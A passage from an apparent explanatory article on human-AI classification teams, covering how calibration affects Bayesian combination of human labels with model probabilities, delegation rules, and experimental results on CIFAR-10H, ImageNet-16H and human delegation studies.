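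combined probability of y = m_y × P(h | y) / [sum of m_k × P(h | k) over every category k]

The values of P(h | y) come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label to pictures of each true category. Here is an invented example.

| Person's label | Picture is a cat | Picture is a dog | Picture is a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Dog" | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
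| "Fox" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Each column adds up to 1. A "dog" label from this person is strong evidence against a cat, because they use it 15 times as often for dogs as for cats. It is much weaker evidence against a fox, because they call a quarter of foxes dogs.

Conditional independence means that within each category, the person's and the model's mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance. The two can still agree often, because two accurate judges will both label most cats "cat". The assumption fails if both tend to mistake blurred cats for dogs.

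### When miscalibration flips the answer

Suppose there are only two categories, and the person is right on 80% of cats and 80% of dogs. The model gives cat a probability of 0.9, and the person says "dog". The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for cat and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for dog, so

combined probability of cat = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69

The team's answer is "cat". But if the model is overconfident, and only 70% of the pictures on which it shows 0.9 are cats, the calculation should have been

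combined probability of cat = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37

The team's best answer is now "dog", which is correct on 63% of such pictures. The rule uses the inflated 0.9, so it picks the other label, which is correct on 37%.

In this example, the person's "dog" divides the odds of cat by four, so the combined answer is still "cat" only if the model's confidence is above 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1). As with a user who follows whichever of the two is more confident, miscalibration changes the answer only when the person's accuracy lies between the model's displayed confidence and its true accuracy. Even when the answer doesn't change, miscalibration makes the combined probability wrong. If the person had also said "cat", the rule would have given 0.97 instead of the correct 0.90.

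With more categories, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability as well as on its confidence in its first answer. Suppose there are 16 categories and the person, still right 80% of the time, spreads their mistakes evenly, so that they call a cat a dog only 1.3% of the time. The model again gives cat 0.9 and the person says "dog". The combined probability of cat is 0.65 if the model spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining categories, but 0.13 if it gives the whole 0.1 to dog.

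The rule depends on the model's probability for the label the person chose, which is often not the label to which the model gives the highest probability. Strictly, the rule needs full-vector calibration, which is infeasible to check with more than a few categories. Kerrigan and colleagues prove a more practical bound on the average error in the products. If conditional independence holds, this error is at most the error in the confusion matrix plus a class-wise measure of the model's calibration error.

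### Results on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of photographs that people had already labelled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 human labels per photograph. ImageNet-16H is the set of noisy photographs that Li and Steyvers used to test their framework for discrimination. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues created this set by treating each photograph as a sum of waves and shifting every wave by a random amount, up to a limit of 80 at the mildest noise level and 125 at the strongest. They then collected 28,997 labels from 145 people.

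For each picture, Kerrigan and colleagues drew one human label at random, so the "human" in their results is a composite of many people. They fitted the rule on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the other 30%, calibrating the networks with temperature scaling. The table gives error rates. The "Labels only" version replaces the network's probabilities with a second confusion matrix, so it ignores how confident the network was on each picture.

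| Pictures and network | Human | Network | Labels only | Rule, uncalibrated | Rule, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80, VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95, VGG-19 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
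| ImageNet-16H, noise 110, VGG-19 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125, VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 19.6% |

The calibrated combination beat both the human and the network in every row, which is complementarity in the ordinary sense. ResNet-110 improved the human's result even though it made more than twice as many errors as the human. Calibrating the network lowered the combination's error rate in 11 of the 12 pairings of network and pictures. The exception was VGG-19 at the strongest noise, where the difference was well within random variation.

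The "labels only" column is the clearest evidence that miscalibration is harmful here. At the mildest noise level, using only VGG-19's labels gave fewer errors (6.8%) than using its uncalibrated probabilities (7.5%). The same was true of GoogLeNet at the two mildest levels. Once calibrated, both networks' probabilities were more useful than their labels.

Kerrigan and colleagues also kept a network's answers fixed and changed only its temperature. When they made the network extremely overconfident, the rule nearly always chose the network's answer, and the team's error rate approached the network's. When they made it extremely underconfident, the team's error rate approached the human's. Combining the human's labels with the calibrated version of VGG-19, which had an ECE of 0.017, worked better than combining them with distorted versions that had ECEs of 0.089 and 0.179.

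A confusion matrix for 16 categories has 256 entries, too many to estimate from a small set. The researchers therefore started by assuming that the human was as accurate as the network in every category, then adjusted this assumption using the observed labels. They also started from a typical temperature of about 1.65, which assumes that the network is overconfident. With these assumptions, as few as ten labelled pictures were enough to fit the rule effectively. The starting temperature would be unsuitable for a newer, underconfident classifier such as ConvNeXt, and ten pictures might not be enough to correct it.

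Anyone who uses the rule outside the selected set it was fitted on also has to allow for a different mix of categories. If the pictures within each category stay typical, the model's probabilities need the correction for class frequency given earlier. The human's confusion matrix can in theory stay as it is, because its error rates are calculated separately for each true category. But people miss more cases of a disease when it is rare, so a confusion matrix from an enriched set may overstate the share of cases a radiologist would catch in a clinic.

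### How large a gap in accuracy complementarity allows

Steyvers and colleagues built a more elaborate model that estimates the dependence between human and network instead of assuming there is none. In their model, the human and the network each have a hidden score for every category. The true category tends to score higher than the others, and the human's and network's scores for the same category are correlated. The network's scores come directly from its probabilities. The human gives only a label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high, from which a statistical procedure infers the likely scores. The procedure also uses labelled pictures to estimate how the network's scores relate to the truth, so it can compensate for some miscalibration without a separate correction.

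The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a network, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A human and a network therefore provide more independent evidence than two humans or two networks. Kerrigan and colleagues similarly found that combining two networks often gave no improvement over the better one.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a stricter standard than usual: a human and a network together must beat both a pair of humans and a pair of networks. To work out when this is possible, let d be the average lead of the true category's score over a wrong one's, in standard deviations. A larger d means higher accuracy. If the human has d_H, the network has d_M, and their scores have correlation ρ, then the best possible combination has

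d_team = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ × d_H × d_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good humans this reduces to d_H × √[2/(1 + ρ)]. The researchers based their predictions on correlations of 0.33 between human and network, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between networks. With those values and 16 categories, the formula gives the following limits.

| Human's accuracy | Network's accuracy needed for the mixed pair to win |
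|---|---|
| 70% | about 54% to 90% |
| 90% | about 76% to 99% |

A second human would help more than the network if the network's accuracy were below the lower limit, and a second network would help more than the human if it were above the upper limit. Correlation between the human's and network's scores narrows this range considerably. If the scores were uncorrelated, a network with an accuracy of only about 44% would help the human, who is 90% accurate, as much as a second human would.

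These limits don't apply to the weaker standard of beating either partner alone. The formula never gives the team a lower d than its better member, so in theory a much worse partner does no harm, but it may not help much. A network that is right half the time would raise the human's accuracy from 90% to only about 91%, even if the two judgements were combined using the partners' exact abilities.

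The network's confidence contributed more to the full model's accuracy than the human's did. At the mildest noise, averaged over five networks, the full model was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% without the human's confidence rating and 91.1% without the network's confidence. At the strongest noise, the three figures were 74.8%, 73.8% and 70.1%. The network's confidence probably matters more because it covers all 16 categories, while the human rates only the label they chose.

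Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined judgements of the same noisy photographs by logistic regression, a simpler method that can take any number of team members. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, they found that dropping confidence made no significant difference to teams that included a human. It did lower accuracy in a second task, in which neuroscientists and language models told real research abstracts from altered ones. For the photographs, the estimate by Steyvers and colleagues is more convincing, because it comes from over a million scored answers. Yáñez and colleagues compared the teams' average accuracies with and without confidence as if they came from unrelated groups, so differences between networks could easily have hidden an effect of one or two points.

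### Double counting

A person and a network that look at the same picture use much of the same evidence. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how far this breaks the independence assumption, using a statistic that is zero when the two sets of labels are independent within each category. It was 0.03 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H with VGG-19, it rose from 0.12 at the mildest noise to 0.31 at the strongest. They describe this dependence as weak. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the statistic is biased upwards when many combinations of labels occur only a few times.

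However, the calibration of the combined probabilities got worse over the same range. Adding the human's label reduced ECE from 0.072 for the calibrated network to 0.040 for the team at the mildest noise, but increased it from 0.073 to 0.085 at the strongest. GoogLeNet showed the same pattern. Double counting would produce this result, because the rule treats the human's label as new evidence even though the network's probabilities already include most of that evidence.

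A modified version of the cat and dog example shows the mechanism. Some pictures are now so unclear that, given everything visible in them, the chance of a cat is 70%. A calibrated model gives these pictures a 0.7 probability of cat. The person sees nothing that the model has missed, and says "cat" on 70% of them and "dog" on 30%, more or less at random. Over all pictures, clear and unclear, the person is right 80% of the time, so the confusion matrix still contains 0.8 and 0.2.

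| Person's label | Combined probability of cat if the model gives 0.7 | If the model gives 0.9 | True chance of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| "Dog" | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

With the calibrated 0.7, the rule always adopts the person's answer, so the team is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of these pictures, although the model alone would have been right on 70%. With an overconfident 0.9, the rule always answers "cat" and is right on 70%. The combined probabilities are wrong in both cases. Overconfidence made the team ignore useful evidence in the earlier version of the example, but here it stops the team from counting the same evidence twice.

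Nalisnick and colleagues consider a model that already gives the true probability of every label for every picture, and a person whose label depends only on the same picture. They prove that the rule for combining the two must make the probabilities worse, unless the person's labels are unrelated to the truth. They predicted that better model calibration would reliably improve the combination only when the human and the model use different information.

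To test this on ImageNet-16H, they varied the temperature of VGG-19 at the mildest noise level. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination, whether judged by accuracy, ECE or the penalty used in training. They report similar trends on CIFAR-10H after artificially making the human labels less reliable.

For the opposite case, the researchers used HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions, each with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The model received only the photograph. The "humans" were other programs, and the researchers could choose what information to give them.

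| Information the simulated human used | Version of the model that gave the best combination |
|---|---|
| The same photograph, through the same network | The worst calibrated for accuracy, the fifth-best calibrated for ECE |
| Photograph and patient data | The third-best calibrated |
| Patient data only | The best calibrated |

The first row fits the example above. A copy of the network adds nothing, so the most accurate team ignores it, which is what happens when the model is extremely overconfident. The pattern also held when the researchers made as many as 30% of the simulated humans' labels wrong at random, or replaced as many as 40% with one fixed diagnosis. The prediction held in 55 of 56 comparisons, including those with a fourth simulated human, a weaker network that saw smaller photographs.

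The HAM10000 results are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about practice, because few doctors would diagnose a skin lesion from the patient's age and sex without looking at it. A doctor who sees both the lesion and the records is closest to the second row, where calibration was near, but not at, the best setting. In the ImageNet-16H experiment, each of the five runs tested the combination on about 360 pictures, too few to determine precisely which temperature was best calibrated.

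These findings are consistent with the benefit of calibration that Kerrigan and colleagues found. A calibrated network can make a better team with a human than the original network or a strongly distorted one, even if another temperature would do better still. Calibration is still a sensible default for this rule, especially when there are too few labelled pictures to tune the combination directly. With enough pictures, it would be better to choose the temperature that gives the best combined result.

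Double counting can happen even when every judge's error rates are known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three language models as judges, two of which share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A rule that assumes the judges are independent picks the wrong label, even though it uses the exact error rates of all three. People can also double count when they weigh a model's advice against their own opinion.

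One solution is to estimate the dependence, as Steyvers and colleagues do. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a panel of experts and tests it on CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and two medical tasks. The method predicts the whole panel's decision after asking only some of its members, and it needed fewer questions than the alternatives. Because it treats the panel's majority as the truth, the results show that it saves experts' time, but not that it improves accuracy.

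### Why the human's calibration is lost

Even without double counting, reducing a person's judgement to one label discards information. Suppose a model gives cat a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 pictures. The person can see that 50 are clear and 50 are blurred. There are cats in 45 of the clear pictures and 25 of the blurred ones. The person's private probabilities are perfectly calibrated, at 90% for the clear pictures and 50% for the blurred ones, and they say "cat" at those rates.

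On average the person will say "cat" on 45 clear pictures, of which 40.5 are cats, and on 25 blurred ones, of which 12.5 are cats. That makes 53 cats in 70 pictures, or 76%. The inputs to any formula are the same for all 70 pictures, the model's 0.7 and the label "cat", so the result must be the same for all of them. The best number is 0.76, which is what the combination rule gives. It is correct over all 70 pictures, but 14 points too low for the clear ones and 26 points too high for the blurred ones.

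Nalisnick and colleagues prove this as a theorem. It applies when the person can tell two groups of pictures apart but might give the same label in both, the model sometimes gives the same probabilities in both, and the true frequencies differ between the groups when the label and probabilities match. A technical condition also requires different model outputs to give different combined probabilities, so that errors at different outputs can't cancel. Under these conditions, no formula that uses only the label and the model's output can be calibrated within the person's groups. A confusion matrix doesn't help, because it averages the person's behaviour over all pictures of a category, clear and blurred alike.

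The model's calibration is easier to keep than the human's. As long as independence holds, the combined probabilities remain calibrated within the groups the model distinguishes, because the formula receives the model's full list of probabilities. In a simulation of the best possible formula, ECE was zero within the model's groups. Within the human's groups, it was 0.09 when the human and the model had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent. Independent information still makes the combination more accurate, but it makes delegation harder.

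Nalisnick and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to collect several labels for each picture from the same person, since someone who answers "cat" nine times out of ten shows that they give "cat" a probability of 90%. This works only if the answers are independent, and a person who remembers the picture will probably repeat their first answer. The other is to calibrate the model separately within the groups that the person distinguishes, which requires knowing what those groups are. Asking people how sure they are is easier. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a three-level confidence rating added between half a point and one point to the team's accuracy.

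## Dividing the images between model and human

Merging two answers requires a human label for every image. Delegation avoids this by assigning each image to either the model or the human, so the result depends on choosing the right one for each image.

### The delegation rule

If all errors are equally bad and human time costs nothing, the best rule is simple:

give the image to the human if P(human is right on this image) > P(model is right on this image)

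Ideally, an image goes to the human when the human is more likely than the model to classify it correctly. Nalisnick and colleagues judge practical rules against this ideal. A calibrated model's confidence gives its own chance of being right. The human's chance is harder to estimate, because the human hasn't seen the image yet. The easiest estimate is the human's average accuracy, used for every image. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, that average was 0.717, so the rule gave the human every image for which the network's confidence was lower.

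A fixed threshold like this requires much less than full confidence calibration. As with advice and combination, miscalibration changes the outcome only if the threshold lies between the model's displayed confidence and its real accuracy. Close to the threshold, even a small calibration error can send an image to the less accurate judge, but this reduces accuracy only slightly because the two judges are about equally good there.

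In the earlier example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.59, the miscalibration does no harm when the threshold is 0.717, because the model's real accuracies of 84% and 70% fall on the same sides of the threshold as its confidences. The human judges the 50 pictures at 0.59, and the team gets about 77.9 of the 100 right, compared with 77 for the model alone. With a different human, the same miscalibration leads to fewer correct answers. The table assumes that the human is equally accurate on both groups and that the threshold equals that accuracy.

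| Human's accuracy | Right answers using displayed confidence | Right answers using calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 74.5 | 77 |
| 71.7% | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| 88% | 86 | 88 |

In the first row, the rule assigns the images at 0.59 to the human, although the model does better on them. In the last row, it assigns the images at 0.95 to the model, although the human would do better.

### When people delegate and when the network does

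In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person labelled the same 100 ImageNet pictures, choosing from ten labels per picture, only one of which was right. They earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each right answer. One group worked without help, and another could press a button marked "Delegate this question to the AI". People in the second group knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answer, and they earned the 5 cents if that answer was right.

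| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 77.0% | – |
| People alone | 71.7% | 13.2 points |
| People delegating to the network | 74.0% | 10.1 points |
| Network delegating to people | 87.0% | 4.2 points |

People who could delegate images to the network did about 2.4 points better than people who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They would have done even better by delegating every image. When the network delegated images to people, accuracy was 10 points higher than when the network worked alone, and only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the network.

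The researchers calculated the 87.0% after the experiment. The 146 people in the last row classified all 100 pictures without help, as the first group did. The researchers then paired each person with the network and applied the rule with its threshold of 0.717. The threshold came from the first group, so it was not tuned to these people's answers. Its exact value mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for every threshold the researchers report between 0.65 and 0.81.

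This design ensures that the gain comes from dividing the work and not from people classifying differently. But nobody in the experiment worked only on pictures where the network had low confidence. People who did might pay more attention, or tire sooner. The comparison may also favor the humans, who chose from ten labels while the network was trained on a thousand. The paper doesn't mention restricting the network to the same ten. If the network ranked all thousand, some of the human contribution came from having fewer labels to choose from.

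The published range of scores is better evidence about the network's confidence than the match between its mean confidence (0.769) and its accuracy. The best pair scored 98%, so the network was wrong on at most two of the pictures it kept, and at least 21 of its 23 errors were among the pictures it handed over. Fügener and colleagues also calculate an upper limit of 89.9%, which counts a picture as correct if either the human or the network was right. The simple threshold came within three points of that limit.

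### What people knew about their own ability

People delegated much less effectively because difficulty affected their choices only on the easier pictures. On the 59 pictures that at least 70% of unaided people got right, they delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. On the other 41, they delegated a picture that 20% of people could classify about as often as one that 60% could.

A second study, with 453 new participants, tested three explanations: that people didn't know a good strategy, that they didn't want to use the AI, or that they couldn't judge their own ability. Everyone rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every picture they rated below 4. For a third group, the software applied that strategy.

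| Version | Pictures delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the strategy to people more than doubled delegation, so Fügener and colleagues reject reluctance to delegate as the reason people delegated poorly. Enforcing the strategy raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over free choice (p = 0.048), but this only matched the network working alone. The researchers blame a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people were poor judges of what they knew. Average certainty rose with accuracy on the 59 easier pictures but had no detectable relationship with it on the 41 harder ones.

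The word "lack" is too strong, because people's certainty ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the pictures they kept at the four levels of certainty. However, they couldn't tell a hard picture from a nearly impossible one.

The strategy may have been part of the problem because it compared a person's certainty with the network's overall accuracy of 77%, rather than with its accuracy on the pictures that people found doubtful. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the pictures they kept, the network was right on only about 59% of the pictures it received. Handing over pictures at certainty 3, where people were right 68% of the time, might then have gained nothing. The 59% is a rough figure and may be too low, because the researchers suspect that some people claimed full certainty to avoid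 automatic delegation.

Feedback made almost no difference in a third study, conducted with 289 people in 2021. Half of the participants saw the network's answer and the right answer after each picture. They delegated 12.4% of pictures, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback, and their accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 53.4%. Accuracy was much lower than in 2018, which the researchers link to a general decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic.

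These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people aren't reluctant to delegate. Someone who was right on 54% of the pictures could have reached 77% by delegating every picture, yet the median participant in both groups delegated 1%. Either carelessness or reluctance could explain both the low accuracy and the rare delegation.

The fourth study lowered the resolution of all 100 pictures, which made them harder than the ones the network had trained on. The network's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone averaged 48.1%. The researchers again simulated delegation by the network, this time with a range of thresholds. A threshold of 0.50 gave the highest accuracy, about 63%.

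This suggests that the network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, at least around 0.5. The best threshold for a calibrated model is close to the human's accuracy, while the best threshold for a badly overconfident model is higher. This check is rough, because people's accuracy on the pictures the network doubted may have differed from their overall 48.1%.

### Showing confidence before and outcomes after

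People deciding whether to delegate an image to an AI need to know how likely the AI is to be right about it. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues tested two ways of helping them judge this. Some participants saw the AI's certainty before deciding whether to delegate, some learned afterwards whether the AI had been right, and others got both kinds of information or neither. An earlier short paper, *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI* (Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues, 2022), reports 560 participants. With 100 images each, they made 56,000 decisions.

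The study also measured delegation effectiveness, meaning how far people made use of the AI's complementary strengths.

| What people saw | Images delegated | Effective delegations, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Certainty beforehand | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Outcome afterwards | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

Regressions that allowed for differences between people and between images gave a similar pattern. Certainty alone made people delegate more often, but had no statistically significant effect on how effectively they delegated. Outcomes alone made them delegate less often and less effectively. People delegated significantly more often and more effectively with both kinds of information than with neither.

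*Enhancing AI Use* explains this as a process of forming and testing expectations. The certainty score gives the user an expectation about one image, and the outcome confirms or contradicts it. An AI error at 55% certainty is roughly what the user expected, but an error with no score is just a disappointment, and earlier research found that people can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Users who see scores without outcomes never find out whether to believe a displayed 90%. Seeing both lets people learn how well calibrated the model is, much as participants in the moving-dot experiments did.

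The evidence that users need to see both certainty and outcomes is weaker than the evidence that seeing both is better than seeing neither. In the regressions in the appendix to *Enhancing AI Use*, the estimated effect of showing both exceeded that of showing certainty alone by less than one standard error, for frequency and for effectiveness. Showing outcomes clearly stopped being harmful once people could also see certainty, but it may not have added much benefit. The benefit of showing both was statistically significant only in the second half of the images. That fits gradual learning, although the estimates for the two halves were too imprecise to show a definite change.

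### How finely the allocating rule must be calibrated

A rule that uses one average for the human's ability doesn't account for what the human is particularly good or bad at. Nalisnick and colleagues work out how much detail the ideal rule needs. Their rule gives an image to the human if the human's estimated chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence. The estimate is calibrated with respect to some grouping of the images, so it equals the human's real accuracy in each group.

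They prove that, exact ties aside, the rule makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group contains both images that the human should judge and images that the model should judge.

Suppose a set contains 50 images of birds and 50 of dogs. The model is right on 75% of each, and its confidence is 0.75 on every image. The human is a birdwatcher who gets 90% of the birds right but only 50% of the dogs.

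| Grouping used by the rule | Estimate of the human's accuracy | Who judges | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 70% | Model judges everything | 75 |
| Birds and dogs separately | 90% and 50% | Human judges birds, model judges dogs | 82.5 |

Both estimates are calibrated for their own grouping, but using the coarser one gives 7.5 fewer right answers. The rule can group all breeds of dog together if the human is worse than the model at every breed, but it has to separate terriers from the rest if the human is excellent at them. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the finer the groups must be. In the extreme case, the rule would have to contain so much of the human's expertise that the team might no longer need the human.

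A rule can be useful without being the best possible rule, which the theorem describes. The threshold of 0.717 raised accuracy from 77% to 87%, even though it relies on the coarsest possible grouping, in which all pictures count as equally hard for people.

The theorem also implies that, in practice, the component that estimates the human's chance of being correct should receive the model's probabilities as well as the image. Many existing systems estimate this chance from the image alone, so their grouping of images must reproduce the distinctions in the model's confidence as well as find the images where the human is better. Nalisnick and colleagues expect the missing input to matter less when the classifier and the rule that allocates images share most of one network.

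Finer groups can't help if the rule can't separate them without information available only to the human. For example, there might be 100 scans that the software can't distinguish, each with a calibrated model confidence of 0.75. The doctor also has the patients' records. In 50 cases the record contains a decisive clue, and the doctor is right 95% of the time. In the other 50 the record is misleading, and the doctor is right 45% of the time.

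The doctor's average is 70%, so the best available rule gives every scan to the model, which gets 75 right. A rule that used the records would send the first 50 scans to the doctor and the rest to the model, for 85 right answers. Extra training data, recalibration or a different threshold cannot add those ten correct answers, because the two kinds of case cannot be distinguished without the records.

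The loss disappears only if the doctor's chance of being right is always above or always below the model's confidence, whatever the record contains. Otherwise, the rule has to use the records or something that reflects them. Nalisnick and colleagues consider merging both answers a more natural choice when the human has a lot of private information, because the doctor's label then brings some of that information into the result. Their results on delegation are mathematical, and they did not test them on real human decisions.

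### Measuring how people respond to the model

The rules so far treat human accuracy as already known to the designer, but it may depend on what the system shows people and which cases it sends them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure these effects directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026. In their experiment, people judged whether written statements were true or false, but the method suits any yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is malignant.

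Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. An AI deciding alone answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V has a suitable shape, as it did in this experiment, the best policy is

automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise show x to a person and let them decide

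Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. Automation is useful only because real people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't. The paper calls V a sufficient statistic because the designer can find the best policy from V and the distribution of x without knowing why people respond as they do.

This assumes that x is all that matters about the AI's message. A displayed 0.7 must lead to the same human accuracy whether the AI's underlying assessment is always 0.7 or is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half.

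To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o on display.

| Displayed x | Person who sees x | AI alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | Automate |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | Automate |

People did better than the AI when its displayed probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they overruled it too often, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Distrust of the AI had little effect. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 1 than when it was 0.5.

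The researchers then used V to predict the accuracy of several policies, and tested these on 2,000 new people.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show x on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide x on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see x | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without x | 67.3% | 68.9% |

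The best policy beat the AI alone (73.3%) by 1.6 percentage points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities on the rest added almost nothing, because uncertain predictions give people little information.

People did better without x than V predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. This breaks the assumption that only x matters. The problem could be worse with noisy photographs, which are often hard for both people and the AI. V would also take far more data to estimate for pictures with many possible labels, because it would then depend on the whole list of probabilities.

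The method also predicts how people's accuracy changes with the cases they receive. Suppose the AI judged only the statements it considered more than 58% likely to be true, and people judged the rest. Those remaining statements would be false more often than usual, and people who realised this would adjust. V predicts that they would get 65.3% of them right. If they instead answered exactly as they did when they judged every statement, they would get 61.2% right. The 87.0% calculated by Fügener and colleagues also assumes that people's answers don't change with the cases they receive, so a live team might do somewhat better or worse.

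V can be reused when the AI improves, provided people respond to the new model's probabilities in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues combined their original estimate of V with new assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

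### When x is miscalibrated

If x is wrong, the rule uses a wrong estimate of how accurate the AI would be alone. Suppose the AI shows 0.75 for a group of statements of which only 57% are true. The rule automates them, and the AI is right on 57%, whereas people shown the correct 0.57 would have been right on 64%. Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. If the AI shows 0.57 for statements of which 81% are true, the rule assigns them to people, although the AI alone would have been right on 81%. V can't be used to predict how accurate people would be on these statements, because it describes how people respond to accurate probabilities.

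Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement, because a designer with labelled cases can recalibrate the AI. That was true for them, as they had nearly 42,000 labelled statements, and 45,030 human judgements for estimating V. It's a much stronger requirement for someone with 100 hand-picked images. If a disease is more common in those images than in a clinic, the boundaries between automation and delegation will also be in the wrong place for that clinic, unless the designer corrects x for the difference in frequency.

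Since people gave the AI's confident answers too little weight, a designer might deliberately exaggerate them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this, assuming people kept responding to the displayed numbers as before. The AI would show 100% whenever the real probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. With people making every decision, the designer would expect an accuracy of 74.7%. But if people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated probabilities, because people could no longer tell a 76% case from a 99% one.

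## Why calibrated confidence can still fail a user who knows more than the model

Suppose a model gives each of 100 chest X-rays a 70% chance of pneumonia, and 70 of the patients have it, so the 70% is calibrated. The doctor has also read the patients' notes, which the model never sees. She strongly suspects pneumonia in half of the patients and only mildly in the rest.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Patients | With pneumonia | True chance | Displayed chance |
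|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 45 | 90% | 70% |
| Mild | 50 | 25 | 50% | 70% |
| All patients | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

The displayed number is 20 points too low for half of the patients and 20 points too high for the other half, and no single number would be right for both groups. The harm depends on how sure the doctor has to be before she treats someone. If she takes the 70% at face value and treats whenever the chance is above 60%, she treats everyone, including 50 patients whose real chance is only 50%. If the treatment is riskier and she requires 80%, she treats no one, including 45 patients who show strong signs of pneumonia and do have it.

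The doctor can avoid both mistakes by treating only the patients she strongly suspects. That rule is easy to discover because common sense suggests that, among patients with the same displayed number, those she suspects more are more likely to have the disease. The problem is harder when stronger suspicion means a lower chance of disease.

### When higher confidence means a lower chance

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that ordinary calibration can leave a rational user unable to make the best decisions. They consider a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether to treat a possible case of pneumonia. The user has a few levels of confidence that the disease is present, and disease is more common at the higher levels. She is rational if raising either her confidence or the model's, with everything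 else unchanged, never makes her switch from treating to not treating.

The theorem is that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated but every rational rule does worse than the best possible rule. The proof begins with a small grid, shown here with numbers filled in for 60 patients, ten in each occupied cell.

| Doctor's confidence | Model shows 40% | Model shows 50% | Model shows 80% |
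|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 diseased | – | – |
| Medium | 2 of 10 diseased | 8 of 10 diseased | – |
| High | 8 of 10 diseased | 2 of 10 diseased | 8 of 10 diseased |

In each column, the share of patients with the disease matches the model's prediction. For example, 12 of the 30 patients to whom the model gives a 40% chance have the disease. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients have the disease at her three confidence levels.

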